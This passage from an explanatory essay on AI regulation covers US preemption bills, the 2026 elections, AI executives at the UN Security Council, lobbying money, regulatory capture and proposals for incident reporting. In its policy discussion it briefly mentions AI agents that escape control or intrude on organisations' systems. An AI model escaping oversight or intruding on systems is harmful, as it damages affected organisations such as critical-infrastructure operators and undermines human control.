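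In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing additional requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but still let them regulate companies that deploy AI. In November Trahan published an outline of a revision with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Politico reported that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when developers use AI to build its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

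The November elections made this version more likely to advance, because Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past opponents in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four others to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than those totals. A law that tightens the rules on frontier developers before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's consent or many Republicans to vote against him.

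### The case against heavier regulation

AI rules can quickly become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, and it may cover harmless ones as computing gets cheaper. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a lighter one in May 2026. Legislators who write detailed safety rules now might force developers to keep running tests that no longer reveal much.

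California tried to deal with this by letting developers update their frameworks and by having its technology department recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. This works better than fixed technical rules, but it leaves more of the decision to the developer. The speed of AI development is also a reason not to freeze state law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who wants his state to adopt safety rules, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

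A second objection is that the fixed costs of regulation could protect the largest companies from new competitors. If lawyers, tests and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by reserving its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom the same cost would be at most 4% of revenue. However, this exempts a small developer with a very capable model from most of the rules.

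The objection is stronger against the many state laws on how companies use AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told the same panel as Fiefia that conflicting state rules could drive small businesses out of some states. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) lists Illinois, Colorado and California among the leaders in AI oversight. A company that sells in all three needs to know how their definitions differ.

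The trade group CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that count includes every kind of AI law, so it is little help in estimating the cost of the few that address catastrophe. Clear rules can also speed up adoption. Chief Executive's *As AI Risks Proliferate, CEOs Should Press The U.S. To Establish Guardrails* cites a finding that 62% of firms are waiting for clearer regulation before they fully adopt AI. That finding is self-reported, and many of these firms may simply want to know who is liable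 when a chatbot makes a mistake.

Opponents also worry about rivals abroad. An American law doesn't bind a developer in China that sells only there, and if American companies slow down, they may lose their lead without making the world safer. This is a powerful argument against a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to publish a safety framework or report an escaped agent, since these take some staff time and hardly delay a model. The EU's rules also apply to foreign developers that sell in Europe, so companies can't avoid them by moving.

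David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the Trump administration's framework as an answer to "50 different state regulatory regimes" that could stifle innovation and cost the United States its lead. His argument has a sound constitutional basis, because models are national products and one state shouldn't set policy for everyone by default. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as fraud and deepfakes. But until Congress passes a law covering those catastrophic risks, striking down the state rules would leave American developers with only the accord and their own promises.

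### AI companies at the Security Council

Watkins and Weissbeck advised business leaders to help governments make policy. AI developers have done this more visibly than anyone else. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue addressed the United Nations Security Council. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* in The Times of Israel.

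Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Only states can agree on most of these. Verification is the hardest, since inspectors would need access to data centres that governments regard as strategic assets.

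The governments were divided. Britain and France supported public rules, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders. The United States opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Given its opposition, the United States could veto any binding Council resolution.

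Yoshua Bengio, who also spoke, said that governments should not accept the companies' claim that developers "are trapped in a race", because the companies created the race through their own choices (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). He is right that each company could do more alone, though the game suggests that this would achieve less than he hopes. His conclusion that governments need to set binding rules follows either way.

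Amodei also promised the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. This is hard to reconcile with the weaker policy on pauses that the company adopted in February. Unlike a speech, a law could settle which of the two applies.

### Lobbying and election money

Developers and their trade groups have taken different positions on actual laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI safety bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to late amendments. The California Chamber represents businesses of all kinds, so a food company or a hotel chain may have been part of the opposition without ever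 having discussed the bill.

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and both had money from the technology industry. Public First, which wants stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others in technology, spent at least $54 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

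Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won (59%), compared with 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed (85%), and two of Leading the Future's races are still undecided. These rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The clearest contest between the two groups was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side.

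Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who ended up supporting state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Voters' views probably limit what such spending can achieve. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. But a group that opposes regulation needs fewer allies than one that wants it, because a minority in the Senate can block a bill.

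Individuals also gave larger sums. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. Brockman had also planned to double his $25 million donation to Leading the Future, but withdrew after OpenAI employees protested the campaign against Bores. His donations were personal, and Altman may sincerely want democratic control of AI, but a legislator who hears from both men still has reason to wonder what regulation OpenAI would accept.

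### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out or prices up. Capture can happen without bribery if officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from nobody else.

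The companies usually care much more about regulation than the public does. Suppose a weak rule is worth $1 billion in total to five developers and costs 300 million people the same amount. Each developer gains $200 million, so it can afford lobbyists and experts. Each member of the public loses about $3.33 and has little reason to read the proposal. With an extreme risk, the public's expected loss may be far larger, but a small change in the chance of something that has never happened is hard to notice.

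Critics of AI regulation fear the kind of regulatory capture that keeps competitors out. The head of the Federal Trade Commission has warned about such "moat-digging". Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with this fear but doesn't confirm it. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little new from Anthropic while making its rivals publish them too. The law also spared small companies most of the burden, which a company trying to block new competitors would be unlikely to want. A better test of a developer's motives is whether it supports a rule that would delay its own next model.

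Capture can also produce weaker rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department approved buyers with links to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, which suggests that the administration gave commercial interests a good deal of weight. The lobbying doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, and there were arguments for it on other grounds.

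Governments need to consult AI companies despite the risk of self-serving proposals, because much of the knowledge about frontier models exists only inside those companies. SB 813 addresses this by requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving proposals, but they share an interest in lenient audits, as do auditors who want to be hired again. The groups therefore also need other members who want strict audits.

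### What a company outside the industry could contribute

A deploying company can fill that role because it suffers when a supplier hides a fault. It also knows things that developers and legislators don't. The electricity company could tell officials how long it can run the grid by hand, which actions by an agent could cut off a hospital, and how quickly it would need a warning to disconnect its agents. Companies that deploy AI are among the groups California's agency is to consult under SB 813, and the Super Intelligence Force also plans to consult operators of critical infrastructure.

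The most useful thing a company could ask legislators for may be a better duty to report incidents. This duty could cover every real intrusion by an AI agent, whether or not anybody is injured, and require the developer to notify the affected organisation within 48 hours. It could also require developers to describe the method of attack to operators of critical infrastructure before the public learns of it. These requirements would have helped Services Australia, would cost developers little, and wouldn't give the company asking for them an advantage over its competitors.

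Leadership Now Project, an American group of business leaders, published a roadmap in November 2026 that calls for compulsory incident reporting, liability rules for AI, and government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. The last two could cost the group's own supporters money, because a company might have to pay for harm its AI agents cause or lose a model it relies on. The supporters therefore deserve more trust than people who ask only for rules on others.

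Before a company testifies or signs a letter, it should find out what its trade associations are telling legislators. If its chief executive calls for safeguards while its association asks a governor for a veto, the veto request may have more effect. The company can ask the association to publish its position and the amendments it wants, and can disagree in public. Most companies are not used to this, but it costs far less than funding an election campaign and avoids the conflict of interest that comes with donations.

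A company should also tell officials about its own interests, such as which developers it pays and which products it is waiting for. A bank that supports a power to halt dangerous models should decide beforehand whether it would still support that power if the first model halted were the one it planned to use in all its branches, and give its answer when a legislator asks.
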